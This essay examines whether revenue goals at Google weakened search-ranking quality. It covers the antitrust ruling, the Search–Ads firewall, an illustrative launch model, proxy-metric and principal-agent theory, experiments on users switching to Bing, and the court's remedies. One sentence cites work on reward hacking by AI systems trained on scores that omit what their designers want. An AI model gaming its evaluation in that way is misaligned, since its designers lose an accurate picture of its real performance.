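During the trial in October 2023, Megan Gray, a former Federal Trade Commission lawyer and former general counsel of DuckDuckGo, had made a more specific accusation in Wired. She wrote that Google deletes queries and replaces them with ones that earn more. In her example, somebody searches for "children's clothing" and Google secretly searches for a particular brand of children's wear instead. Search Engine Roundtable reprinted the passage with a reply from Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, who wrote, "We don't." Sullivan said that Google matches ads to related search terms in one process and organic results to the query in another, which doesn't involve ads.

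Gray had relied on a slide that she saw in court for a few seconds. Google later released the slide, which is titled "Advertisers benefit via closing recall gaps". Pixel Envy's *Some Followup on the Unfounded Claim Google Replaces Queries for Financial Gain* explains that the slide is about showing ads on searches that use synonyms or related phrases. For example, an advertiser who chose "children's clothing" could reach someone who typed "kids' clothes". Google documents this feature publicly, and it doesn't change the organic results.

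Wired withdrew the article, saying it did not meet the magazine's editorial standards. Gray admitted she might have misunderstood the slide and said she would have dropped the clothing example. She stood by what she called the central point, that the search and ads teams work together to turn non-commercial queries into commercial ones.

Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, found this plausible but thought that her documents didn't establish it. He also thought she had made the real question harder to examine, because Google could now deny a precise accusation without answering the vaguer worry behind it. A few weeks later he found better material in the April 2019 presentation of the shared commercial goal. Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads* reports that on one slide Google's staff claimed a "strong separation between Ads and Search" and added that the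 two teams were "working together to recapture this commercial intent". Heer noted that this could innocently mean more accurate ads on shopping searches. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two groups pursue unrelated goals.

### Separation and self-interest protected it

In its defence, Google promises on its page about search ads that "no one can buy better placement in organic Search results", because it sells only ad space. Sullivan went further on Twitter, where he wrote that search is "completely separate from ads" and that Google uses no advertising signals to judge relevance. Search Engine Roundtable (2019) dates his posts to 20 April 2019, six days before the presentation about working together. Dischler made a similar claim under oath. In testimony that Google sent to Search Engine Roundtable, he described a "church and state separation", meaning that the organic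 team doesn't use data from the ads team to rank results.

Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's ranking for more than 18 years, objected to how the court had used Google's experiments on search quality. In posts that Search Engine Roundtable (2025) collected, he wrote that he had set up the experiments himself but "never learned about the effect on ad revenue", because people in search see only measures unrelated to money. An engineer who doesn't know which of two changes earns more can't favour it for that reason.

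Moulton thought the firewall also made commercial sense. He wrote that the people who set Google's basic principles understood that changing the ranking to influence revenue would harm the product and, in the long run, the company. On his account, users who get poor answers use Google for fewer tasks, so the company protects its future income by keeping short-term revenue out of the engineers' decisions.

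Moulton works for Google and was annoyed with the court, but he is a good witness to what he was and wasn't shown. His account is less informative about the people above him. The court relied on an internal study that compared revenue with search quality, so somebody at Google did see the two together. Gomes, Fox and Thakur knew that revenue was weak and spent a week arguing about it. A firewall can keep revenue figures out of an engineer's test results while the managers who choose the engineer's projects think about money every day.

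A defender of Google can find a decent answer in the emails. Gomes and Thakur resisted the pressure for growth, and Gomes and Raghavan later agreed to replace the query count with SUN. If a safeguard is meant to make people object when the pressure for revenue is too strong, the emails are roughly what one should expect when it works, since staff who had stopped caring would have argued less.

The safeguard consisted largely of the people involved. Gomes objected most strongly in a draft to Raghavan that he apparently never sent, and Google later gave Raghavan his job. But the attitude was arguably more widely shared. Thakur had resisted before Gomes did, and Pichai's memo kept Gomes's senior managers in place under Raghavan. The change of metric could also outlast the people who agreed to it. How much protection it gave depends on whether SUN rises only when people are better served, and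 replacing one count with another can't guarantee that.

### No bad faith needed

One sign of monopoly power is that a company can make its product worse without losing money, so the government could show that Google had this power without proving that anyone had degraded the ranking. *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that an internal study had found Google could lower the quality of search without losing revenue. It also reports that Google admitted it changes its product without worrying that users might go elsewhere. The judge called this "something only a firm with monopoly power could do".

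He attributed Google's position partly to a cycle that helps the leader. More users give a search engine more data, which improves its results and attracts more users. A larger audience also attracts advertisers, whose money pays for the default placements that bring in still more users. A rival with few users can't easily start the cycle. Google had held more than 80% of general search since at least 2009.

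This offers an explanation for ranking problems that requires neither Zitron's villain nor a breach of Moulton's firewall. Suppose an honest engineer finds that results for home repairs have got worse, and fixing them would take ten people six months. In a competitive market, a manager who refused would lose users to a search engine that did the work. At Google the users mostly stay, so the manager can assign the ten people to something that raises usage or revenue. Nobody has decided to harm the results, but the correction comes later or never, and there is no warning because the figures that would trigger one haven't changed.

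This is an inference from the ruling, and the ruling also contains the best objection to it. The judge called Google the best search engine and wasn't persuaded by the government's argument that the default contracts weakened the company's own incentive to invest in innovation. Google's ability to let search quality slip doesn't show that it did so, and the harms he found from its market power were mostly in advertising, where Google could charge more for text ads and let their quality fall. Google also has stronger competition for shopping searches than its share of general search suggests. The judge found no monopoly in the wider market for search advertising, partly because of Amazon's rapid growth.

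Defenders of the monopoly view can answer that a company may invest heavily and still fix some problems slowly. Google could be the best search engine yet worse than it would have been with a close rival, and nobody can observe that better version. The California Lawyers Association describes a company that gained its position through innovation and was then found to have kept it by exclusionary means, which is consistent with strong early incentives that weakened later. Amazon gives Google a reason to maintain good results for shoes and televisions, but it offers little competition for questions about medical symptoms or school opening hours, and many such searches carry no ads.

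The ruling goes no further on this question because the judge didn't have to decide it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained before the trial that a dominant company breaks antitrust law only when its conduct stifles competition, so a badly maintained ranking isn't an offence in itself.

### Where the readings part

These views overlap more than their holders admit. The firewall may have kept revenue figures from ranking engineers while growth targets still influenced which projects they got, and weak competition may have meant that Google lost little by the arrangement. Choosing between the views, or judging how much of each is right, requires settling three points of fact.

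Moulton thinks worse results lose money, because people bring fewer tasks to a search engine that serves them badly. The court relied on the internal study that found no loss of revenue, but Moulton disputes the court's reading of the experiments. Zitron's argument requires that worse results increase revenue, at least for a quarter or two. If worse results instead reduce revenue soon enough for managers to care, they will protect users out of self-interest even where the firewall fails.

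How to read the record depends partly on whether the usage measures track benefit to users. If SUN and similar counts rise only when people get more done, a growth target pushes engineers towards better search, and the 2019 quarrel was about wording and workload. If the counts also rise when people struggle, a team can meet its target while unintentionally making search worse. Gomes feared something like this when he objected to using query counts to decide launches.

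**Where revenue goals entered decisions.** Google's denials concern the signals that rank organic results, while the emails show revenue goals entering decisions about user growth, search suggestions in Chrome and the release date of a phone layout. A revenue goal would be part of the correction loop if it decided which ranking faults engineers worked on first, even if no engineer saw a revenue figure. A goal that affected only the number of ads would leave the loop alone, though users would still have to scroll past the ads.

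## When a correction process also serves a second goal

A small model devised for this reference helps show how these three disagreements affect each other. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Google.

Suppose engineers keep proposing changes to a ranking. Each change has an effect q on users' benefit and an effect r on revenue. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the average proposal does nothing for users or revenue, and about two thirds of proposals fall between −1 and +1 on each scale. The correlation between the two effects is ρ (rho). If ρ is positive, changes that help users tend to earn money too, and if it is negative they tend to lose money. The company launches a change if

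**q + λr > 0**

where λ (lambda) is the weight it gives to revenue. At λ = 0 it considers only users. At λ = 1 it accepts a loss to users whenever the gain in revenue is larger on these scales.

Take a change that saves people a second search, with q = 1 and r = −0.8. At λ = 1 it scores 0.2 and the company launches it, but at λ = 2 it scores −0.6 and the company drops it. A change with q = −0.5 and r = 0.6 fails at λ = 0 and passes at λ = 1. Pressure for revenue therefore costs users some good changes and also lets in some bad ones. The average benefit of the changes that the company launches is

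**mean benefit = 0.80 × (1 + λρ) / √(1 + λ² + 2λρ)**

The 0.80 is the average of the positive half of the bell curve, which is what users get when the company launches every change that helps them and no others. The rest of the formula is the correlation between a change's benefit to users and its launch score.

### The threshold

| Weight on revenue | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
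| λ = 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| λ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| λ = 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
| λ = 3 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

When ρ is zero, revenue has the same effect on launch decisions as random noise. The mean benefit falls from 0.80 to 0.56 at λ = 1 and keeps falling towards zero as λ increases. It never becomes negative, because changes chosen for their revenue are as likely to help users as to hurt them.

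When ρ is −0.5, the mean benefit to users is 0.40 at λ = 1, zero at λ = 2 and −0.15 at λ = 3. In the term 1 + λρ, the 1 comes from the company's concern for users, and λρ is the harm to users from pursuing revenue. The two cancel when λ = 1/|ρ|. With a milder conflict of ρ = −0.2, the company would have to weigh revenue five times as heavily as users before its launches stopped helping them on average.

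Below the threshold, a company under pressure still improves its product, but more slowly. With ρ at −0.5, ten launches add an average of 8 units of benefit at λ = 0 and 4 units at λ = 1. Users see the search engine improve in both cases, and nobody can observe the 4 units they missed in the second. The district court's view that Google has the best search engine in the industry is compatible with both cases. Above the threshold, each round of correction does harm on average, though the work may look much the same to the people doing it. The company still launches half of all proposals, as it does at every value of λ in this model.

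We can learn little about λ from a company's refusal to make an outrageous change. If turning off spelling correction had q = −3 and r = 1, the company would reject it at any λ below 3. Gomes could therefore be right that Google would never do such a thing, even if Google weighed revenue twice as heavily as users. At that weight, with ρ at −0.5, its launches would have no benefit for users on average.

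A little commercial pressure reduces the benefit to users only slightly. With ρ at −0.5 and λ at zero, launches reduce revenue by 0.40 on average. A company that wants its launches to break even on revenue needs a λ of only 0.5, which reduces the mean benefit from 0.80 to 0.69. Chrome's 2019 rule that some launches could lose queries as long as the total rose was a similar constraint, and it needn't have harmed users much.

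When publishers game the ranking, less commercial pressure is enough to make it worse for users. Suppose gaming removes 0.5 units of user benefit in the time Google needs for one launch. At λ = 0 users still gain a net 0.30 per launch, but at λ = 1 with ρ at −0.5 they lose 0.10, and the break-even λ drops from 2 to about 0.84. The ranking can then get worse even though the average launch improves it, because gaming removes more benefit than the launch adds.

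### When the company can't see the benefit

So far we have assumed that the company knows q exactly. In practice it relies on rater scores, clicks and search counts. Suppose it launches whatever raises one such measure, and that the measure's correlation with users' benefit is c. With no revenue pressure, the mean benefit is 0.80 × c. At c = 0.5 it is 0.40, the same as for a company with a perfect measure, λ = 1 and ρ = −0.5. Even if an outsider learned that a ranking had improved at half the possible speed, they could not tell whether an imperfect measure or revenue pressure was the cause.

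If c is negative, the measure tends to rise when the search engine fails users, so the company harms users even without revenue pressure. At c = −0.2, each launch leaves users worse off by 0.16 on average.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues at Google defined almost the same quantity in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) and called it proxy quality. It is the correlation between an experiment's measured effect on a short-term metric and its true effect on the long-term outcome. Across 307 experiments on a recommender system, the five measures they compared had proxy qualities from 0.03 to 0.30. Their long-term outcome was a metric that drives company decisions, so these figures don't show how well any of the measures tracked users' benefit, and they may not hold for a search engine.

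Their formula separates two reasons for a low c:

**c = a / √(1 + n)**

Here a is the correlation between the true effects on the metric and on the outcome, and n is the noise in the experiment relative to how much the metric's true effect varies between changes. If a is 0.6 and n is 1, c is 0.42, and including many more users can raise it towards 0.6. Noise can bring c close to zero but can't make it negative. If a is −0.2, a larger experiment makes c worse, moving it from −0.14 towards −0.2. Google's very large number of users is therefore an advantage only if a is positive. Fast metrics can also have a drawback, since *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that metrics which respond strongly in short experiments tend to detect fewer movements in the long-term goal.

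When the measure is poor, less revenue pressure is enough to harm users. If the company adds λr to an imperfect measure, its launches start to harm users when λ exceeds c/|ρ|. With ρ at −0.5, that threshold is 2 for a perfect measure (c = 1), 1 for c = 0.5, and 0.6 for c = 0.3.

### Rewarding the part that can be counted

A company can accidentally raise λ by rewarding the part of a job that it can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) includes the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care he takes over details, and pays him a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best bonus is zero, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

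The builder is content to work some hours without a bonus, and he finds those hours equally burdensome however he divides them. Without a bonus, he will therefore divide them as the homeowner instructs. Any bonus for finishing faster makes him stop attending to details, because only the hours he spends on speed earn him more. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is then worthless to the homeowner. A negative bonus is no better, because the builder stops trying to finish on time and also works fewer hours.

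The result is extreme because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder can swap hours freely between the two kinds of work, that his pay rises in a straight line with the measure, and that the work nobody can measure is essential. They also consider tasks that make each other easier, and there the employer should reward the measured task more. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) considers a salesperson whose sales the firm can measure perfectly but whose effect on its reputation it can measure only badly. If sales and reputation compete for the salesperson's time, the commission should be lower than the sales are worth. Google is closer to this case because rater scores do measure quality, though poorly. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the 1991 model to AI systems trained on scores that omit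 part of what their designers want.

The theory is relevant even if ranking engineers never earned a bonus for raising queries. Holmström argues that much the same distortions arise when people work for promotion or their superiors' approval, and that a performance indicator can change behaviour because it shows people what management wants. An OKR for query growth could therefore influence engineers even if their pay didn't depend on it.

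Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to divide the work. In their model of two equally able workers, the best arrangement gives one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other those that are hard to measure, with weak rewards. The division of labour between Ads and Search that Fox described in early 2019 looked much like this. On this theory, Thakur had good reason to refuse the user targets. Google arguably weakened the arrangement when it named the heads of both groups as owners of one commercial goal, and again when it put both groups under Raghavan.

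The theory also applies to Moulton's firewall, which bans showing revenue figures to ranking engineers. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who can't reward the main work accurately should rely more on prohibitions. They assume that an outright ban is easier to enforce than a limit, and give the example of an office that forbids personal phone calls because it couldn't hold them to 2% of working hours.

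Holmstrom and Milgrom warn, however, that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to divide work, since tasks such as producing a lot and producing it well can't always be separated. Search and Ads fill the same page, so a change by one can affect the other. A more basic difficulty in applying the theory to Google is that the employer in their model wants the unmeasured work done well and is trying not to discourage it. Weak incentives and separate jobs can keep such an employer's λ, the weight on revenue, from rising by accident, but they don't stop an employer from deliberately setting it high.

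### What the model leaves out

The launch model adds up the benefits of changes as if they were independent. Small changes to a results page can each look harmless in a test but together produce the two and a half screens of ads that Fox described. The damage may appear only once people are tired of scrolling, and a company that judged each change separately could not attribute it to any single launch.

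The model also holds λ constant, although pressure rises and falls with the quarterly figures. Suppose λ was 3 for the seven weeks of the code yellow and zero for the rest of 2019, with launches spread evenly and ρ at −0.5. The mean benefit for the year would be 0.67. With a steady λ of 1, it would be 0.40, so mild pressure all year would harm users far more than the emergency. The everyday targets in the emails may deserve more attention than the code yellow, which has received most of the publicity.

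Nobody in the model learns, and adding learning could make the results better or worse. A company that sees users leaving can reduce λ before much harm is done. But engineers notice which proposals their managers approve, and may start to propose more changes that raise revenue and fewer that save people a search. The model leaves out this effect because it keeps the supply of proposals the same.

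Staff can also make a measure less predictive by trying to raise it. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report an example from a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. A team might find that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60, and then send notifications every 7 days to raise the early figure. The early figure would rise, but it would no longer predict the later one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, so c can fall without any gaming by publishers.

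### How the disputes map onto the model

The dispute over whether worse search results lose money is about ρ. Moulton's position implies that ρ is positive, at least in the long run. A company could then pursue revenue alone and still improve its results, since at ρ = 0.5 the mean benefit never falls below 0.40. Zitron's argument requires ρ to be negative for a quarter or two. Both could be right, because r can stand for this quarter's revenue or for the next ten years'. The participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs, but they named changes to content quality and relevance among the exceptions. If the court read Google's internal study correctly, ρ is near zero or below it. If ρ is zero, pressure slows correction but doesn't reverse it, which is similar to the neglect that the monopoly argument predicts.

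The value of c depends on how well SUN and similar counts track benefit to users. When Gomes objected to judging launches by query counts, he was in effect claiming that c is low, or even negative, for that measure.

The remaining dispute is about where revenue goals entered decisions. The weight on revenue, λ, can be zero when an engineer tests a launch and well above zero when a manager chooses projects.

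The sign of ρ matters most for the critics' case. If ρ is positive and the measure is sound, revenue pressure cannot make correction harmful, however strong the pressure is. The 2019 emails would then be, at worst, evidence of slower improvement.

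## Whether worse results cost a search engine money

In 2020, Google ran an experiment to test how worse search results would affect its revenue. For about three months, it degraded some of the large components of its ranking, including Navboost, which learns from past clicks, and the component that handles synonyms. This lowered Google's quality score, IS, by one point on a scale of 0 to 100, about twice the loss Google would expect from removing Wikipedia from its results. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that global search revenue fell by only 0.66% to 0.99% when quality dropped.

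The numbers come from a July 2020 internal presentation, "Connect Search Quality Improvements to Growth". Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, cited it in the slides for his *Direct Testimony of Prof. Michael D. Whinston* (2023) as evidence of "low consumer responsiveness to quality".

Google ran the experiments for a different reason, which was to check whether a higher IS score meant a more helpful search engine. Nayak, the search engineer, told the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) that his colleagues had long believed this "almost as an article of faith". They took the amount people searched as a sign of how helpful they found the search engine. Nayak found it remarkable that people who don't know a ranking change has launched still "subliminally notice" better results and search more. Google redacted the size of this effect on usage, so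 the only public figure is for revenue.

In the study, usage rose and fell linearly with IS over the range tested, but the data scientists warned that the relationship might not be linear beyond that range. Nayak explained that Google might lose far more traffic than the study implied if it made search much worse.

In his findings of fact, Judge Mehta wrote that a significant loss of quality would not cause a significant loss of revenue. Later, in the legal analysis, he wrote that Google "would not lose search revenue" at all, and the law firm Jenner & Block repeated that version in its summary. Only the first version fits a revenue loss of 0.66% to 0.99%, which would be about $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion of the $146 billion in advertising revenue that Google booked in 2021.

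The judge treated the study as direct evidence of monopoly power, along with Google's admission that it doesn't consider whether a change will send users to another specific search provider. That statement is less damaging in full, because Google also says that it considers what users need and that they will get their information elsewhere if it fails them. The judge called the direct evidence limited and relied mainly on Google's market share and the obstacles facing new search engines, so his finding of a monopoly doesn't depend on how one interprets the study.

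### Whether one percent is a lot

Moulton, who had set up the experiments, wrote in May 2025 posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable that the judge had apparently mistaken big numbers for small ones. He also posted a slide he had worked on, which he said showed enormous user growth from ranking improvements. He said the ranking team had boasted of adding a couple of Wikipedias to the web and, separately, of bringing in many users, and that the Justice Department had then divided one by the other to argue that ranking didn't matter.

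For somebody deciding whether to fund a ranking project, Moulton is right. At the study's rate, a fix that raises IS by a hundredth of a point is worth about $10 million to $14 million a year on 2021 revenue. Ten engineers working for six months would cost $2.5 million, assuming each costs $500,000 a year. A manager who cared only about money would therefore approve the fix, which weakens the argument that a company without close rivals will neglect its ranking. The manager might still refuse if the same ten people could earn the company more on another project.

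The number looks small as a measure of how strongly users punish bad results, which may mean that they have few good alternatives. But nobody has published the same experiment for a search engine with close rivals, so we don't know how large a fall to expect. We also can't say how large one IS point is compared with Google's lead over Bing, because the public copy of Whinston's slides omits the difference between their scores.

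The comparison with Wikipedia may overstate the damage. Moulton wrote that the conversion was only meant to convey the scale, and that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever run an experiment that removed Wikipedia. If Wikipedia vanished from the index, many of the same facts would still be available on other pages, so users could lose two Wikipedias' worth of IS and still find most of what they wanted.

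Moulton had a statistical objection as well. He wrote that the study compared two very noisy measures, across changes of different kinds, and that the correlation therefore "substantially understates the underlying effects". To see why, imagine plotting many experiments on a chart, with the measured change in IS along the bottom and the change in usage up the side. Raters make random errors, which spread the points sideways and make the line through them flatter than it should be:

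**measured slope = true slope × share of the variation in measured IS that is real**

If half of the variation is rater error, the true loss of revenue per point is twice the measured one, or 1.3% to 2.0%. For the loss to be 5%, between 80% and 87% of the variation would have to be error. Noise in the usage figures makes the slope less certain but doesn't flatten it. Nayak's description of a straight-line relationship suggests that Google fit a line through several experiments, so the objection is fair in principle. It would be much weaker if the revenue estimate came from one large degradation that raters had scored on many queries. Moulton gave no estimate of the error, so the objection doesn't show that the effect is large.

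Random error of this kind also can't change the direction of the effect. In March 2019 Gomes had said that turning off ranking improvements would be an easy way to raise the number of searches. The 2020 experiment did this in part, and revenue fell over about three months, whereas Zitron's theory implies that it should rise. In the launch model of the previous section, this is some evidence for a positive ρ, meaning that what helps users also tends to earn money, at least for broad damage to components like these.

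The experiment is less informative about other kinds of damage. People complain most about declines in page quality (Google's score for trustworthy sources). Nayak testified that when Google slightly improves page quality, its live experiments tend to look slightly worse because people miss the clickbait. If the experiment had lowered page quality instead, Google might therefore have lost little or no money in the three months.

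Three months is also a short time to lose a habit. The people in the experiment had been getting good results from Google for years, and newspapers weren't reporting that it had become worse. If results became permanently worse for everybody, the press would cover it and Microsoft would presumably advertise it. The long-run loss could then be much larger than 1%, though we can't estimate how much larger from the experiment.

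### When poorer results pay

The revenue figure combines two effects that can pull in opposite directions. People who get poor organic results may search less, but they may also click more ads, because the ads are now the best thing on the page. In the earlier example, 1,000 searches earned Google $60. Suppose that poorer results raise ad clicks per search by 5%, so that 1,000 searches earn $63. Google then breaks even if it keeps 60/63 of its searches, which means it can afford to lose 4.8% of them. In general, if revenue per search rises by a fraction g, the break-even loss of searches is

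**g / (1 + g)**

Suppose that users have no good alternative and make only 2% fewer searches. Google earns $61.74 from the remaining 980 searches, so it makes money from the poorer results. If users could easily switch to a strong rival, perhaps 8% of searches would go. Google would then earn $57.96 and lose money from the same change. The engineers and the ranking are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the alternatives available to users.

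If ad clicks per search rose by 1% while the ranking was degraded in the experiment, searches must have fallen by 1.6% to 2.0% to produce the reported loss of revenue. The revenue figure may therefore understate how strongly users reacted, because extra ad clicks offset part of the loss. That would support Moulton's view of how much people care about ranking, and also the critics' claim that bad results have a financial upside.

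The gain is more tempting when it comes before the loss. Suppose the 5% gain in ad clicks is immediate but users drift away at 1% a quarter. Google earns more than before for four quarters and less from the fifth onwards, and by the ninth it has lost everything it gained. A manager who has to meet this year's plan would call the change a success. Moulton recommended a paper on measuring usage partly for its warning that short-term and long-term usage can move in opposite directions.

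The effect on revenue also depends on which searches Google loses. If it lost only searches that carry no ads, its revenue would not fall that day. At the trial, Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, was asked whether Google answers such queries because it hopes the person will later type one that it can make money from. He replied, "Something of that sort, yes," according to one of Whinston's slides. A bad answer about a medical symptom might therefore lead someone to search for running shoes elsewhere a month later, but the lost revenue would be hard to trace to that answer.

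Economists had studied this conflict before the lawsuit. The title of White (2013), *Search engines: Left side quality versus right side profits*, refers to the old results page, which had free links on the left and ads on the right. In White's model, good free links attract users but take business away from the ads. They can also make each visitor worth less to an advertiser, because a free link to a competing shop may force the advertiser to cut its price. Suppose an advertiser makes $40 on a sale and one visitor in ten buys. It can pay up to $4 for a click. If competition from the free links forces it to cut its price by $10, a click is worth only $3. Better free links can thus reduce the price of ads as well as the number of clicks on them.

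Competition between search engines reduces their incentive to provide worse results but doesn't necessarily remove it. In *Search Quality and Revenue Cannibalization by Competing Search Engines*, Taylor (2013) found that competing engines can settle at low quality even if better results cost nothing to produce, because each engine's organic links compete with its own ads.

The temptation is greater for a dominant company. Suppose improving its organic results reduces a search engine's ad clicks by 5%. It must gain 5.3% more searches to make up for that. Whinston estimated that Google had 89.2% of general searches in the United States in 2020 and Bing had 5.5%. If Google had to win all the extra searches from rivals, it would need about 43% of theirs. Bing would need only about 0.3% of its rivals' searches. Google could also grow by getting people to search for more things, which Moulton says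 happens when results improve. For a company of Google's size, the incentive to improve depends heavily on whether he is right.

Neither model describes Google. Both concern searches that could carry ads, but most searches have no ads for a good organic result to compete with. Even a dominant company has other reasons to invest. Judge Mehta cited the appeals court's observation, in its ruling against Microsoft, that innovation can increase a monopolist's market share and delay competitors' arrival. Google told the court that it sets annual goals for raising its IS score, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve*.

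### Users who learn to ignore ads

Google has measured a delayed cost of this kind, though for ads instead of organic results. In *Focusing on the Long-term: It's Good for Users and Business*, three of its employees, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), examined whether people who see many bad ads become less willing to click on any ad, which they called ads blindness. They called the opposite, a greater willingness to click after good experiences, ads sightedness.

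An ordinary experiment can't separate what users learn over time from the immediate effect of the ads. If one group sees more ads than another, their clicks will differ simply because their pages differ. The researchers therefore showed one group the changed ads for a long period, then gave both groups the same page. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned.

Google also used a method that could measure users' learning before the experiment ended. It showed one group of users the changed ads every day. Each day it also showed the same ads to a newly chosen group, who had little previous exposure to them. Both groups saw the same kind of page, so the difference in their clicks measured how much the first group had learned so far.

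People learned to click on ads more or less readily depending on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked on before. Quality was measured by how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. The researchers then built a model that predicted the long-term effect from measurements available in a short test, so that Google didn't have to run every experiment for months.

Google acted on the findings by giving ad quality more weight in the auction and halving the number of ads on its mobile search pages. In a short experiment, the cut would have looked like a mistake, because removing ads immediately reduces clicks. But the researchers estimated that people would become more willing to click on the remaining ads, enough to raise revenue in the long run.

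This is the best evidence for Moulton's claim that looking after users is good business. Google found that it had been showing more ads than was good for its own business, and it gave up short-term revenue to correct that. It could do so because the harm to users eventually showed up in ad clicks, which Google counts carefully. The method would not detect an annoyance that doesn't put people off ads. The correction also had limits, since Fox was still complaining about the number of ads on phones four years later.

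The same learning could work against users when it applies to organic results. If the organic results for hotel searches get worse while the ads stay good, people will learn that the ads are the quickest way to a hotel and may start with them next time. This would be ads sightedness, and it would raise Google's revenue for as long as the organic results remained poor. Whether poor organic results reduce revenue in the long run therefore depends on whether people leave the page or turn to its ads.

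### Whether users would leave

The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Bing matches Google's quality on desktop computers, although Google is much better on phones. Yet Bing handles only a small share of searches. If users compared search engines carefully, they would be more evenly divided between the two on desktop computers. If Bing's equal quality there doesn't persuade people to leave Google, a slight decline in Google's quality probably wouldn't either.

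One explanation is that most people keep whichever search engine their browser came with. In 2016, Google estimated that it would lose significant revenue if it were no longer the default in Apple's Safari browser, according to slides shown to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. It based the worst case on what had happened to Google Maps when Apple launched its own maps app. This assumed that search users would respond as maps users had, but Google relied on the assumption while paying billions of dollars to be the default.

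Defaults can't fully explain which search engine people use, because "google.com" is one of the most common searches on Bing. Many people whose computer defaults to Bing use it to get to Google. They may know from experience that they prefer Google, or they may never have properly tried Bing.

Europe was a partial test of how Google behaves when people can choose their search engine. In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google for using its Android phone software to strengthen its search engine. Google responded with a choice screen that asks Android users in Europe to pick a search engine from a list. The U.S. Department of Justice's exhibit list includes a July 2019 Google presentation called "Go big in Europe". A colleague emailed it to Gomes and others on 12 July, a week before a meeting with "Ruth", presumably Ruth Porat, Google's chief financial officer.

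The plan was a response to the choice screen, and it fits the government's argument that Google tries harder where it could lose users. Gomes replied at the trial that the investments were marginal. His answer is compatible with either side's case. Google may have had little to add because it was already doing nearly everything useful for European users, or it may have expected few of them to leave. Even a marginal investment is some response to competition, but the plan, despite its enthusiastic title, can't establish that search in Europe got better. A much more informative test would use the IS scores Google already has to compare European countries before and after the choice screen, with countries that had no such screen as a control.

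Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with desktop search users in the United States, described in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They required some Google users to actively choose between search engines. They paid others to use Bing for two weeks and then let them choose. They switched another group's default from Google to Bing and tracked who changed it back.

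The active choice raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. Switching is evidently not much trouble, since few more people switched when the researchers removed the trouble. Using Bing for two weeks had a much larger effect. People who had accepted the payment thought better of Bing afterward, and 33% of them preferred to keep using it. Many of those whose default had changed never changed it back, which suggests that they weren't paying attention.

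The researchers then used a model to estimate that Bing's share would rise by 15 percentage points if people had accurate beliefs, paid attention and could switch without effort. That would be a big change for Bing, but most people would still use Google.

These results help explain how Google could get somewhat worse without losing many users. People leave only if they notice the decline and believe that another search engine is better. Those who underestimate Bing and seldom think about their search engine will do neither until the decline is large. The straight line in Google's 2020 study would then bend at some point, as the company's data scientists warned it might. Until then, Google gets only a weak signal that anything is wrong.

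The experiment also partly supports Google. Two thirds of the people who were paid to try Bing didn't prefer to stay with it after using it for two weeks. For them, Google's position rests on quality. The experiment covered desktop computers, where Bing is at its best, so a similar test on phones might well have favoured Google more.

### What the court ordered

The government's first proposed remedy would have changed how people come to use Google. According to the Department of Justice's *Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), it would have stopped Google from paying for search distribution and made it sell Chrome, through which more than 30% of searches pass. Google might also have had to sell Android.

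Judge Mehta refused to break up Google and let it keep paying for default placement. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work Even if Company Stays on Top*, groups the remedies he ordered into three kinds. First, Google's default contracts may last only one year and may not tie one Google service to another. Second, Google must give qualified competitors access to parts of its web index and to data on what users search for and click on. Third, it must license its search results and text ads to them. A competitor may use the licensed results for up to 40% of its queries in the first year, and that share is meant to shrink over the five-year licence. The order runs for six years, with a technical committee to help enforce it, but both sides have appealed.

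Sharma, whose research on the remedies received money from one of Google's competitors, expects the limits on default contracts to achieve little. Google can pay for the default again each year, and the judge accepted that nobody could outbid it. The one-year limit could still make a difference if Google's quality collapsed. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that there was "no price" at which Microsoft could have persuaded Apple to switch to Bing, because Bing wasn't good enough. Apple therefore cares about quality, and it can now reconsider the default every year for millions of people who would never change it themselves.

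But Apple can't be relied on to prevent a small decline in quality. Google pays it a share of the ad revenue from Safari searches, and those payments came to $20 billion in 2022. If poorer organic results made people click more ads, Apple would earn more too. It would have a financial reason to object only once the decline drove away enough people to cancel out the extra clicks, which is also when Google would start losing money.

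How much the shared data would help rivals is disputed. Edward Fox, a computer scientist who testified for Google, retrained several of its ranking signals on roughly as much data as Bing has and had human raters judge the results. He concluded that the difference in data explained only 2.9% of the gap in quality between the two search engines. The US District Court for the District of Columbia gave his conclusion little weight. The judge reasoned that if Google could do nearly as well with so much less data, it would have little need to collect and store so much. He also noted that Google had done nothing with the finding except present it in court, and that Fox's test could not measure what Google had learned from its data over 20 years of development.

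Allcott and colleagues reached a conclusion closer to Fox's by a different method. They used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how more data would improve Bing's results, and found that access to Google's data might not increase Bing's market share much. But Bing already has a lot of data, and a small search engine that starts with almost none could gain more from the same access.

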